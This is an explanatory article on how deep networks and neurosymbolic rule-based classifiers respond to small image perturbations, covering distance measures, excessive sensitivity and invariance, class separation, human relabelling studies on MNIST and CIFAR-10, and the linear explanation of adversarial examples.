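# How deep networks and symbolic rules generalise under small changes to an image

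## Images, labels, deep networks and rules

Image classification means giving a picture a label, for example "ship" for a photograph of a ship or "3" for a scan of a handwritten three. A program that does this is a classifier. Most image classifiers in use are deep networks, which compute the label from the brightness of the pixels using thousands or millions of numbers fitted to examples during training. Symbolic rules instead derive the label from a few abstract properties of the picture, such as whether a digit has a closed loop.

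Deep networks and symbolic rules can behave differently when an image changes slightly. Such a change is called a perturbation, and its size is judged by a stated measure of distance. The correct label is the one that the task's definition, or a panel of careful people, gives the image. Most small perturbations leave that label unchanged, but a few alter it. A good classifier keeps its answer when dust lands on the scan of a 3, and changes it when a pen stroke turns the 3 into an 8.

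### Images as lists of numbers

To a computer, an image is a list of *d* numbers between 0 and 1. In a greyscale image, each number gives the brightness of one pixel, from black to white, so an image *h* pixels high and *w* pixels wide has *d* = *hw*. A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so *d* = 3*hw*. MNIST and CIFAR-10 are two image collections often used in this field. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels, so *d* = 784. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of thing, such as ships, frogs and trucks. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels, so *d* = 3,072.

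Write δ for the list of differences between two images, one entry per value. Three distances are in wide use:

- ℓ∞, the largest change to any single value: max |δᵢ|
- ℓ2, the ordinary Euclidean distance: √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)
- ℓ0, the number of values that differ at all

For colour images, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) measures ℓ0 by counting altered pixels instead of altered values. Each pixel has three values, so the pixel count can be as low as a third of the value count.

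Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps in which ordinary image files store brightness, gives an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 (about 0.031), an ℓ0 distance of 3,072 and an ℓ2 distance of √3,072 × 8/255 (about 1.74). Turning one black pixel white in the same image changes three values by 1 each, so ℓ∞ is 1, ℓ0 is 3 and ℓ2 is √3 (about 1.73). A faint shift across the whole picture and a single conspicuous dot are therefore almost the same size in ℓ2, or Euclidean, distance, but very different sizes in the other two.

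*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of networks by their resistance to perturbations, adopted 8/255 as its ℓ∞ limit for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 as its ℓ2 limit. Both limits come from earlier work, where they were chosen so that the correct label should stay the same, but they allow quite different perturbations. The even shift in the worked case is right at the ℓ∞ limit and more than three times the ℓ2 limit, while a change of 0.5 to one value meets the ℓ2 limit and is about 16 times the ℓ∞ limit. A claim that a classifier "tolerates small changes" therefore means little without a distance measure and a limit. None of the three distances matches what people perceive as similar, as Carlini and Wagner concede while using all of them.

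### Classifiers and deep networks

A classifier is a function that takes the list of *d* numbers and returns one label from a fixed set. A deep network builds this function out of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, adds a constant to each sum and applies a simple non-linear function, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output of one layer is the input of the next. The last layer produces one score per class, and a final step, softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 and can be treated as probabilities. The network returns the label with the highest score.

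*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) uses a very small network to recognise MNIST digits. It starts with two convolutional layers, which slide filters of 5 by 5 values across the picture and record how strongly each patch matches. Three more layers follow, with 120, 84 and 10 outputs, the last 10 being one for each digit. The network has about 44,000 adjustable weights, whereas networks for photographs can have tens of millions.

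Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, define the decision boundary between two classes as the set of images for which both classes have equal scores. Each class scores higher than the other on one side of the boundary. The size of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer for an image is the distance from that image to the nearest point where the answer changes. Much of the theory of small changes studies how far away these boundaries lie, and in which directions.

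Training sets the network's weights automatically, starting from random values and using a large set of images with their correct labels. A loss function measures how bad the network's answers are; the usual one is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The training procedure uses calculus to find the direction in which each weight should move to reduce the loss, moves all the weights slightly that way, and repeats this many thousands of times. The network can learn to rely on any pattern in the pixels that helps to lower the loss, because the procedure doesn't specify which properties of a picture to use.

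Generalisation is success on images that were not used in training. The standard measure is accuracy on a test set, which is the share of held-back images that the classifier labels correctly. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) point out in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* that most classifiers are tested only on images from the same source as the training images. A classifier can score highly on such a test and still do very badly on slightly changed versions of the same images, because the changed images may look like nothing in the training or test set.

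### Features, predicates and rules

A feature is a quantity computed from an image, such as the number of bright pixels, the number of closed loops in a digit, or the probability that a network assigns to "has wheels". Either hand-written code or a network can compute a feature. A predicate is a feature that is either true or false, often made by comparing a number with a threshold, as in "more than 150 bright pixels". (Logic programmers use the word more widely, for any relation among several things. For example, Manhaeve and colleagues use a predicate that relates two images to a number.) A rule is a logical or arithmetic expression that derives the label from features alone, such as "If the figure has two closed loops, one above the other, it is an 8".

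The loop rule is easy to read, and its output doesn't depend on slant, size or pen thickness. But where the stroke is only one pixel thick, a single missing pixel opens the loop, the predicate becomes false, and the rule no longer gives 8. How robust a rule is to small changes depends on its features at least as much as on its logic.

A neurosymbolic system combines the two approaches. A network *M* turns the image *x* into features, and a program *P*, which contains the rules, turns the features into the label, *P*(*M*(*x*)). Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) built several such systems in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*. In one, the network classifies a leaf's shape, margin and texture, and the program uses these to derive one of eleven leaf classes. In another, the network predicts eleven concepts for a CIFAR-10 photograph, chosen so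 that their combination distinguishes the ten classes. For example, planes and ships share "is transportation" but differ in "has wheels".

Richards and colleagues acknowledge a problem with the wheels example, which is that a photograph of a plane in flight may show no wheels. Unlike the margin of a leaf, retracted wheels are not visible in the picture, so the network can only get that concept right by using other things in the image that tend to occur with planes. Calling a feature abstract, or giving it a sensible name, does not establish what the network computes it from.

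### Noise, corruption and worst-case perturbation

Random noise is a perturbation drawn by chance, without regard to the classifier. One common method adds an independent random number to each value in the image. Fawzi and colleagues instead pick a random direction in the space of all images and measure how far an image must move in that direction before the classifier's answer changes.

Everyday corruption is the damage that occurs to images in ordinary use. Hendrycks and Dietterich assembled fifteen types of it, grouped into noise, blur, weather and digital effects, and applied each at five levels of severity to photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The types include fog, motion blur, JPEG compression artefacts and random noise, such as the grain that a camera produces in low light. Many of the types other than noise are not small by any of the three distances. Fog, for example,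 changes nearly every value in the image, some of them by a large amount, but people usually still recognise the object.

A worst-case, or adversarial, perturbation is one chosen, within a size limit, to change the classifier's answer. The usual search works like training, except that it holds the weights fixed and changes the pixel values step by step, within the limit, to increase the loss rather than reduce it. Carlini and Wagner credit Szegedy and colleagues with discovering that such perturbations can be too small to see.

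For noise and corruption, researchers report average accuracy over many altered images. For worst-case perturbations, they report robust accuracy, the share of images that the classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the limit. The two measures can differ greatly. If, for each test image, one in a million of the allowed perturbations causes an error, average accuracy under random draws from those perturbations is 99.9999% and robust accuracy is zero.

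Robust accuracy is also much harder to measure, because no one can try every perturbation. A weak search may miss perturbations that cause errors, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value. Croce and colleagues run four different searches in turn, each on the images for which the previous ones found no perturbation that causes an error, and ask outsiders to submit better searches.

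### Two digits and their sum

One toy task combines all of these elements by showing a system two MNIST digits and asking for their sum. Manhaeve and colleagues introduced it in 2018, and *Convex and Bilevel Optimization for Neuro-Symbolic Inference and Learning* (2024) calls it canonical. Its great advantage is that arithmetic determines the correct label, so anyone who can read the two digits knows the right answer.

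One way to add the digits in two images is to train a single network that takes both images and outputs a score for each sum from 0 to 18. The network isn't told that the task is addition. It has to learn 100 possible pairs of digits, as *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) notes, while a network that reads one digit at a time has only ten classes to learn. The sums are also unevenly spread, since ten pairs add up to 9 and only one adds up to 18.

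The neurosymbolic way is to let a network read each digit and let a rule add them. The network does not commit itself to one reading. It produces ten probabilities for each image, and the rule combines them. If p₁(*a*) is the probability that the first image shows the digit *a*, and p₂(*b*) the probability that the second shows *b*, then

P(sum = *s*) = Σ p₁(*a*) · p₂(*s* − *a*), taken over every digit *a* for which *s* − *a* is also a digit.

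Suppose the network gives the first image a probability of 0.9 for 3 and 0.1 for 8, and the second image a probability of 1 for 5. The sum is then 8 with probability 0.9 and 13 with probability 0.1. The number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of images, reaching 100,000 for five. Scallop, the programming language that Richards and colleagues tested, therefore keeps only the *k* most likely combinations that produce each possible answer. The addition rule is easy to extend to numbers of several digits. *DeepProofLog* (2025) does this with a rule that adds column by column and carries.

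The arrangement is attractive because the network can learn to read digits from training data that contain only sums. The formula is smooth, so an error in the sum translates into a correction for each reading. If the correct sum is 8 and the second image already looks like a 5, raising p₁(3) does the most to raise the probability of 8, so training pushes the network that way. Over thousands of pairs, the network usually learns all ten digits, but this is not guaranteed, because reading a 3 and a 5 as two 4s also gives 8. *Symbol Correctness in Deep Neural Networks Containing Symbolic Layers* (2024) reports that some training methods produce systems that get noticeably more sums right than pairs of digits.

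Now perturb the first image of a 3 and a 5. Faint grain leaves the 3 a 3 and the sum 8. A few added strokes close its two open curves, the 3 becomes an 8, and the correct sum rises by 5. Suppose that the strokes turn 25 black pixels white:

| Change to the first image | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 | Correct sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain that moves every pixel by 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 784 | 8 |
| Grain that moves every pixel by 0.2 | 0.2 | 5.6 | 784 | 8 |
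| Strokes that turn 25 pixels white | 1 | 5 | 25 | 13 |

The strokes are by far the smallest of the three changes under ℓ0, by far the largest under ℓ∞, and between the two kinds of grain under ℓ2. The 25 pixels are a realistic number. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, searched for small edits that make people see a different digit, in one case a 3 instead of an 8, and the successful edits under ℓ0 altered a median of 25 pixels. But the position of the changed pixels matters more than their number. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) describes a study of 349 people, nearly all of whom still recognised the images correctly when fewer than 44 pixels were distorted.

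A classifier that gives a different sum for the grainy 3 is excessively sensitive, because its answer has changed although the correct label has not. One that still gives 8 after the strokes is excessively invariant. Both the single network and the network with a rule can fail in either way. With the rule, the addition is exact, so any error comes from misreading the digits. The sum is off by the amount of the misreading unless an error on the other digit cancels it.

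## When nearly identical images have different correct labels

Whether a classifier should keep its answer when an image changes slightly depends on whether the correct label has changed too. Take two similar images, and suppose that the classifier labels the first one correctly. Four things can happen with the second:

| | Same answer as before | Different answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label is the same | Right | Excessive sensitivity |
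| Correct label is different | Excessive invariance | Right, if the new answer is the new correct label |

The condition in the last cell is needed because a network can change its answer when the correct label changes and still be wrong. For example, a few strokes might turn a 3 into an 8, and the network might switch from 3 to 5.

Tramèr and colleagues add two conditions for excessive invariance. The second image must lie within a stated distance of the first, and it must still show a recognisable member of some class.

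Researchers rarely check whether a perturbation has changed the correct label, because human labels are expensive. Instead, they choose a limit on the perturbation's size within which they assume the label stays the same. They then calculate robust accuracy by comparing every answer with the original label, so if a classifier correctly changes its answer from 3 to 8, the new answer is counted as wrong.

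The second image must be recognisable, which excludes images that a perturbation has destroyed. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered CIFAR-10 photographs until they became coloured noise, while a network kept its original answer with almost complete confidence. In a pilot, five people did worse than the network on such images. The network's confidence is a fault, but the noise has no correct label that the network could have switched to.

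It is easy to keep a classifier from being too sensitive to small changes if it is allowed to miss changes that matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) discusses an extreme case, a classifier that gives the same answer to every image. Such a classifier is never excessively sensitive, but it misses every change that should alter its answer.

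### Why similar images can have different labels

Sometimes a small detail decides the class. Tramèr and colleagues show that changing 20 pixels can turn an MNIST 3 into a 5. The same can happen in a photograph if the object is small. In one ImageNet picture, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple and left the rest of the scene unchanged, which moved the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19. A good classifier should change its prediction in both cases.

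Some images are ambiguous, and careful people disagree about them or hesitate. No single label is correct for such an image, and the most useful output is a set of probabilities that reflects the uncertainty. Ambiguity is rare among ordinary MNIST digits. When Tramèr and colleagues showed people 100 unaltered digits, everyone agreed on the label for 98 of them, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

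Sometimes one of the labels is a mistake. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) searched four image collections for the closest pairs of images with different labels. In SVHN, a set of digits photographed on house numbers, one training image appears twice, labelled once as 1 and once as 5. The closest pair of non-identical images also has the labels 5 and 1, and the 1 is clearly an error. In Restricted ImageNet, which groups some of the ImageNet classes into nine broader ones, three images appear twice, each labelled once as a cat and once as a dog.

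If two identical images have different labels, no classifier can get both right, because a network or a rule always gives identical inputs the same output. (A rule also gives the same output for two different images if all their features have the same values, which is called a feature collision.) Conflicting duplicates cause only one unavoidable error among 73,257 training images in SVHN, and three among 257,748 in Restricted ImageNet. MNIST and CIFAR-10 contain no conflicting duplicates. But this search only reveals wrong labels on images that have a near duplicate, so these counts are a poor estimate of how many labels are wrong overall.

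### How far apart the classes are

Yang and colleagues tested a common explanation for excessive sensitivity, which is that images of different classes lie very close together. If they did, an accurate classifier would have to be sensitive to tiny changes, and making it more robust would necessarily make it less accurate.

A set of classes is *r*-separated if any two images of different classes are at least 2*r* apart. Each image can then have a zone of radius *r* around it that doesn't overlap the zone of any image from another class. For *r*-separated classes, there is provably always a classifier that is perfectly accurate and still gives the correct answer when an image is perturbed by up to *r*.

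The proof constructs the classifier directly. Let *Xᵢ* be the set of all images in class *i*, let dist(*x*, *Xᵢ*) be the distance from an image *x* to the nearest of them, and give each class the score

*fᵢ*(*x*) = dist(*x*, *Xᵢ*) / *r*.

The classifier returns the class with the lowest score. A picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least 2*r* from every other class. If the picture is perturbed by an amount *s* smaller than *r*, the triangle inequality implies that its distance to the cat class is at most *s* and its distance to any other class is at least 2*r* − *s*. Since *s* is less than *r*, the cat class is still the nearest. (At exactly *r*, two classes can tie.) No score changes by more than 1 when the image moves by *r*.

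Yang and colleagues checked whether real data meet the condition by measuring the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image with a different label. The last column below is half the smallest such distance between training images, which is the largest perturbation the theorem can cover for those images.

| Data set | Usual ℓ∞ limit | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training | Largest perturbation covered |
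|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.368 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

The SVHN figures leave out the three training images involved in the conflicts described above, and the Restricted ImageNet figures leave out the conflicting duplicates and two very noisy pictures. Without these images, the classes in all four collections are far enough apart for the usual limits. *OCCAM* (Ding, Xu and Lakshmanan, 2025) reports a similar pattern for other collections, including Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. It defines *r*-separation by a distance of *r* rather than 2*r*, so its values of *r* are not directly comparable.

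An ℓ∞ separation is a modest result. Two CIFAR-10 images are 0.212 apart if just one of their 3,072 values differs by 54 of the 255 brightness steps, and two unrelated photographs can be expected to differ by that much somewhere. When Yang and colleagues assigned the labels at random and measured again, the separation was smaller than with the real labels, so the classes do contribute something. The measurements also don't establish separation under ℓ0, since two MNIST digits can be well separated under ℓ∞ and differ in only 20 pixels.

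The theorem proves that a good classifier exists but gives no practical way to find it, because the construction needs every possible image of each class. Trained networks fall far short of that classifier. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network in these experiments had 93.81% accuracy and 0% robust accuracy at the usual perturbation limit. Adversarial training, which trains the network on worst-case perturbations of the training images, gave 83.51% accuracy and 43.51% robust accuracy. The adversarially trained network had about 93% robust accuracy on its own training images, so the shortfall came mostly from poor generalisation to new images.

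Yang and colleagues also trained networks with the test images included. This is normally not allowed, but it is a valid way to show that a suitable network exists. On CIFAR-10, this training gave 100% accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness comes from current training methods and not from the data. The trade-off is unavoidable in an earlier theoretical example, but this does not contradict their conclusion because the classes in that example overlap.

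### Changing a digit until people read it differently

Yang and colleagues assumed that a perturbed image keeps its label if the perturbation stays within the limit. Tramèr and colleagues instead asked people to label perturbed images from MNIST, the only image collection on which networks had become robust to fairly large perturbations.

The program takes a test digit, such as an 8, and searches the training digits with other labels. It rotates each by up to 20 degrees, shifts it by up to 6 pixels, and shears and resizes it, since such changes seldom turn one digit into another. It then picks the version closest to the 8, perhaps a 3 with the same slant and size.

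For ℓ0 edits, the program groups the pixels that differ substantially between the two images into clusters and copies various combinations of clusters from the 3 to the 8. A generative network, trained to produce digits, scores how plausible each result is as a 3. This step halves the number of altered pixels on average, because many differences between two digits are unrelated to their class. For ℓ∞ edits, the program moves the value of every pixel towards its value in the 3 by at most 0.3 or 0.4. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand in a pixel editor that enforced the limits.

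Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An edit counted as successful if at least 70% of the people chose the same new label. The ℓ0 edits succeeded on 55 of 100 digits. For another 34 digits, people still agreed on the original label. The automatic ℓ∞ edits succeeded on 21% of digits at a limit of 0.3 and on 37% at 0.4. Editing by hand raised these figures to 26% and 88%.

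The jump to 88% probably has to do with contrast. With a limit of 0.4, an editor can fade a white stroke to 0.6 and paint a new stroke of 0.4 on the black background, so the old and new strokes are almost equally bright. With a limit of 0.3, the old stroke is 0.7 and the new one is 0.3, so the original digit still stands out.

Tramèr and colleagues next ran several classifiers on the successful automatic edits and compared their answers with the most common human label. The table shows three of them. Binary-ABS is a robust model that turns every pixel black or white before classifying the digit. All robust accuracies are calculated with the original label as correct.

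| Classifier | Robust accuracy at 0.3 | Robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement with people, edits at 0.3 | Agreement with people, edits at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0% | 0% | 33% | 51% |
| Adversarially trained for 0.3 | 92% | 7% | 0% | 16% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 60% | 0% | 8% |

The adversarially trained network agreed with people on none of the digits that had changed class within the 0.3 limit, although by the usual measure it has nearly solved the task at that limit. The ordinary network was wrong on two-thirds of them, so robust training makes excessive invariance worse but is not its only cause. Agreement is higher at 0.4 because a larger edit is more likely to change a network's answer. The ordinary network also did better on the ℓ0 edits, with 80% agreement compared with between 27% and 58% for five robust models. All of these percentages are rough, since only 21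 of the 100 automatic edits at 0.3 met the 70% standard.

Tramèr and colleagues also trained several networks to resist perturbations, each with a different limit on perturbation size. The larger the limit, the less often the network agreed with people about the edited digits. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 agreed with people less often than a network with no robust training.

A mathematical guarantee does not solve this problem. One network in the study has a proven accuracy of at least 87% on the MNIST test set under every ℓ∞ perturbation up to 0.4. On the 100 automatic edits at 0.4, it returned the original label 96% of the time, but its answers matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits edited by hand, they matched 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it guarantees that the network's answer stays the same, and many of these edits change the correct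 answer.

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, found the same effect in another network. Adversarial training raised its robust accuracy from 0% to 88.9% and lowered its agreement with people from 80.0% to 57.9%. The confirmation is only partly independent, because the test used hand-edited digits that Tramèr and colleagues had published.

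Rauter and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by adding 500 automatically edited digits to the training data. The editing program's labels were so unreliable that retraining an ordinary network on them cut its accuracy on unaltered digits from 99.9% to 7.9%. Retraining with labels from ten people instead gave an accuracy of 95.0%. Training on worst-case perturbations and human-labelled edits together produced a network with 79.0% robust accuracy and 71.0% agreement with people. This is a better balance, but each figure is nine or ten points below that of a network trained for that goal alone.

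### Why one size limit cannot prevent both failures

Tramèr and colleagues trace the conflict to using a simple distance to decide which changes are small enough to ignore. For a given image, let ε\* be the size of the smallest perturbation that changes its correct label, and suppose some larger perturbation leaves that label unchanged. A network trained to keep its answer only up to ε\* may still change its answer under the larger, harmless perturbation, but one trained to keep its answer well beyond ε\* must ignore a perturbation that changes the correct label.

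The digit 3 is an example of this. The stronger grain, which leaves it a 3, has an ℓ2 size of 5.6, while the strokes that turn it into an 8 have a size of 5. A network that keeps its answer of 3 for every ℓ2 perturbation up to 5.6 will also label the 8 a 3, but one that is robust only to perturbations smaller than 5 may misclassify the grainy 3. The goldfinch photograph has the same problem, because random noise with the same ℓ2 size as the pineapple leaves the bird clearly visible.

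A distance that matched human judgement would avoid the conflict, but finding one is as hard as classifying the images. With such a distance, every image would be closer to all images with its own label than to any image with a different label. One could then classify every image correctly by keeping a single example of each class and giving each new image the label of the nearest example.

The argument counts against training a network to keep its answer the same for every image within a fixed distance of the original. It does not show that every classifier must have one of the two failures, because a classifier that always gave the same label as careful people would have neither.

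### Images that the data set does not contain

The results of Yang and colleagues seem to contradict those of Tramèr and colleagues. Training images of different MNIST digits are at least 0.737 apart, so the distance-based classifier would label all of them correctly, and its answers would stay the same under every perturbation up to 0.3. But within the same limit, a person using a pixel editor changed the correct label of 26% of digits.

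Both results can be right because they concern different images. Yang and colleagues measured distances between images in the data set. The edited digits lie between those images and are not in the data set. The distance-based classifier would give each edited digit the label of the nearest class in the data set. This is the original label, and people would disagree with it. Adding one successful edit to the data set with its new label would reduce the smallest distance between classes from 0.737 to 0.3 or less, so the theorem could cover perturbations of at most 0.15.

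Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements apply only to the available data, not to every image that could occur. They argue that even if the classes do come close somewhere, such images are too rare to appear in the test sets. This is a reasonable defence of high robust accuracy on a standard test set, but a much weaker one for anyone who wants a classifier to correctly label images that fall between the classes.

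A network can learn to be too robust without doing badly in tests. MNIST digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even an infinitely large collection made in this way might never include a digit like their edited ones. Training can therefore reward a network for ignoring changes that matter. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 should be a very poor clue to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is a fairly good one, even under ℓ∞ noise of 0.4.

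Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a small model, simplified here to two numbers per image. The first, *x*₁, is either +½ or −½, and its sign is the correct label. The second, *x*₂, is either +1 or −1. In general it is almost unrelated to the label, but in a tidied data set its sign matches the label 99% of the time. A classifier that uses only the sign of *x*₂ is 99% accurate on that data set, and no ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 1 can change its answers. But moving *x*₁ by slightly more than ½ changes the correct label but not the classifier's answer. Testing robust accuracy on the tidied data never detects this error, because the test compares every answer with the original label.

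### When people relabel perturbed photographs

Limits of 0.3 or 0.4 are generous, but even the stricter limits used for photographs may not guarantee that an image keeps its correct label. Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which ℓ∞ perturbations of 25/255 misled people about CIFAR-10 pictures. The usual limit of 8/255 is about a third of that.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined this limit. They trained a network that reached a then-record 73.71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and collected the 2,629 perturbed test images, out of 10,000, that it got wrong. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled these images and marked each answer as high or low confidence. The three people later labelled the original versions too.

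An image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this definition, 727 images were invalid. For 39% of these (about 280), most labellers gave the same wrong label as the network. Some of these images showed parts of a bird, deer or dog that were absent from the original. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

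On about 280 deceptive images, people give the same new answer as the network, but the standard measure still counts it as an error. To reach perfect robust accuracy at 8/255, a network would have to disagree with people about these images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would score 90.46% on the full set of perturbed images. Extrapolating from many training runs, they also predict that networks would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power and data.

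The human estimate is weak because it comes from only three people, all from the research team, and assumes that they would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly. They correctly labelled about 64% of the perturbed versions of the 2,629 images and fewer than 90% of the originals, so some of the 727 invalid images may have been unclear before they were perturbed.

Label-changing perturbations of this size are also unusual. These came from a search against a highly robust network, and Bartoldson and colleagues note earlier findings that such perturbations fool people more easily than those computed against ordinary networks. The researchers also found signs that adversarial training produces label-changing perturbations. In one example, training altered a picture of a horse so that it could pass for a dog, but kept the label "horse". If this is common, adversarial training directly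 teaches networks excessive invariance in photographs as well as in digits, but one example is not enough to tell how common it is.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports a less formal observation that supports the same conclusion. A lecture audience saw pictures perturbed by at most 8/255 and chose from a short list of classes. They mostly agreed with the network's changed answers, for example labelling a house as a road and the sea as a mountain. The short list made agreement more likely, and the note does not give vote counts.

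Bartoldson and colleagues suggest removing the invalid images from the test, which raises the robust accuracy of their network from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. The other 1,902 images that the network misclassifies, 72% of its errors, still show their original class by the study's definition, so most of the errors at 8/255 are correctly counted as excessive sensitivity under the standard measure.

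## Why networks react to small changes that do not matter

The classes in the standard image collections are far enough apart that a classifier could avoid excessive sensitivity within the usual limits on the size of a change, but ordinary networks are still too sensitive. Researchers have offered three main explanations: many tiny changes add up to a large change in a score, networks rely on patterns that predict the label but are easy to alter, or networks store so many features that these interfere with one another. All three apply to any network that takes pixels as input, including the one that recognises digits in a neurosymbolic system.

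### The discovery of worst-case perturbations

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest perturbation δ that makes a network give an image *x* a chosen wrong label. An exact search is impractical, so they minimised

*c*‖δ‖ + loss(*x* + δ, wrong label),

while keeping every value between 0 and 1. The first term keeps the perturbation small, the second raises the probability of the wrong label, and the number *c* sets the balance between them.

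The search succeeded on every image tested, and the changes were hard to see. AlexNet, a large network trained on ImageNet photographs, labelled a series of perturbed pictures as ostriches. The average distortion over 64 images was 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

Random noise had much less effect than adversarial perturbations. On MNIST, adversarial perturbations with a root-mean-square size of 0.063 per pixel reduced one network's accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable, but about half of them were still classified correctly.

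The perturbations also worked on networks other than the one used to find them, an effect called transfer. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves and trained separate networks on each. They perturbed test digits to fool one network, then enlarged the perturbations to a size of 0.1. A network with a different layout, trained on the same half, misclassified 98% of these digits, and a network trained on the other half misclassified 43%. Random noise of the same size gave error rates below 3%. Without the enlargement, the same two networks misclassified only 26.2% and 5.9% of the perturbed digits. So the perturbations' effect depends partly on the specific network, but it is not limited to one network or one set of training images.

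Szegedy and colleagues could not explain this. They suggested that the images that cause errors form tiny pockets, too rare to appear in a test set but so finely scattered that one lies near almost every image. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet could enlarge a change in its input. The limits range from 2.75 to 11, and multiplying all eight gives about 790,000 for the whole network. That is large enough to allow instability. As they point out, it does not prove that harmful perturbations exist, though a small limit would have ruled them out.

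### Many tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that no pockets are needed. Their explanation starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each value in the image by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. A perturbation δ shifts the score by

*w*₁δ₁ + *w*₂δ₂ + … + *w*_dδ_d.

Suppose a linear score gives each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, and each value may change by up to 0.0314, the usual limit of 8/255. Brightening every value that has a positive weight and darkening every value that has a negative one, each by the full 0.0314, raises the score as much as possible. Each change adds 0.01 × 0.0314 = 0.000314, and together they add about 0.96.

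Now choose the sign of each change by tossing a coin. The terms are just as large, but about half of them are negative and they mostly cancel. The average shift is zero. Since the variances of independent terms add up, the standard deviation of the total is √3,072 × 0.000314, or about 0.017. In general, for *d* values, weights of size *w* and changes of size ε, the ratio of the worst case to the typical random case is

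*dw*ε / (√*d* · *w*ε) = √*d*,

which is about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

Suppose an image's score is 0.1 above the threshold. Changing each value by only 0.0033, less than one brightness step, lowers the score by 0.1 if the sign of each change is chosen to lower it. With random signs and the full 0.0314 per value, a shift of 0.1 is nearly six standard deviations, and fewer than one draw in 100 million would reach it. Random changes would have to move each value by about 1.74, more than the whole range from black to white, to shift the score by 0.96 in a typical draw.

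The ratio is smaller when the weights are unequal. It equals the sum of the sizes of the weights divided by the square root of the sum of their squares, which is about 0.8√*d* for weights drawn from a bell curve and 1 for a classifier that uses a single value. The gap between random and worst-case perturbations therefore depends on the classifier using many values.

Deep networks consist largely of weighted sums, and the usual non-linear step leaves positive numbers unchanged. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore reasoned that a perturbation designed for a linear function should also work on a network. Their fast gradient sign method calculates whether increasing each value in the image would raise or lower the loss. It then changes every value by ε, in a single step, in the direction that raises the loss.

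On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this crude method gave a deep network an error rate of 89.4%, and the network assigned its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. For a linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s, the method raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

Other experiments in the same work count against the idea of scattered pockets:

- When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image steadily along the gradient-sign direction, the wrong answers filled one continuous stretch of the line.
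- If each network had its own random quirks, averaging several networks should cancel them. An average of twelve networks still had an error rate of 91.1%.
- Training on random noise of size ε left the error rate at 86.2%, while training on gradient-sign perturbations reduced it to 17.9%. Random noise barely moves the scores, so it gives training little to correct.

The linear account would also explain transfer, where a perturbation made for one network also fools another. Networks trained on the same task should learn roughly the same weights, so a perturbation that matches one network's weights also matches another's. When a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified a perturbed digit, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time.

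### Why random noise needs to be so much larger

Fawzi and colleagues extended the √*d* ratio to non-linear classifiers, using ℓ2 distance. Suppose the decision boundary is flat and its nearest point is at distance *r* from an image. The worst-case perturbation goes straight towards that point and has size *r*. A random direction points almost entirely along the boundary. A direction of length 1 has *d* components whose squares add up to 1, so the component towards the boundary is typically about 1/√*d*. Random noise must therefore have size about *r*√*d* to change the answer.

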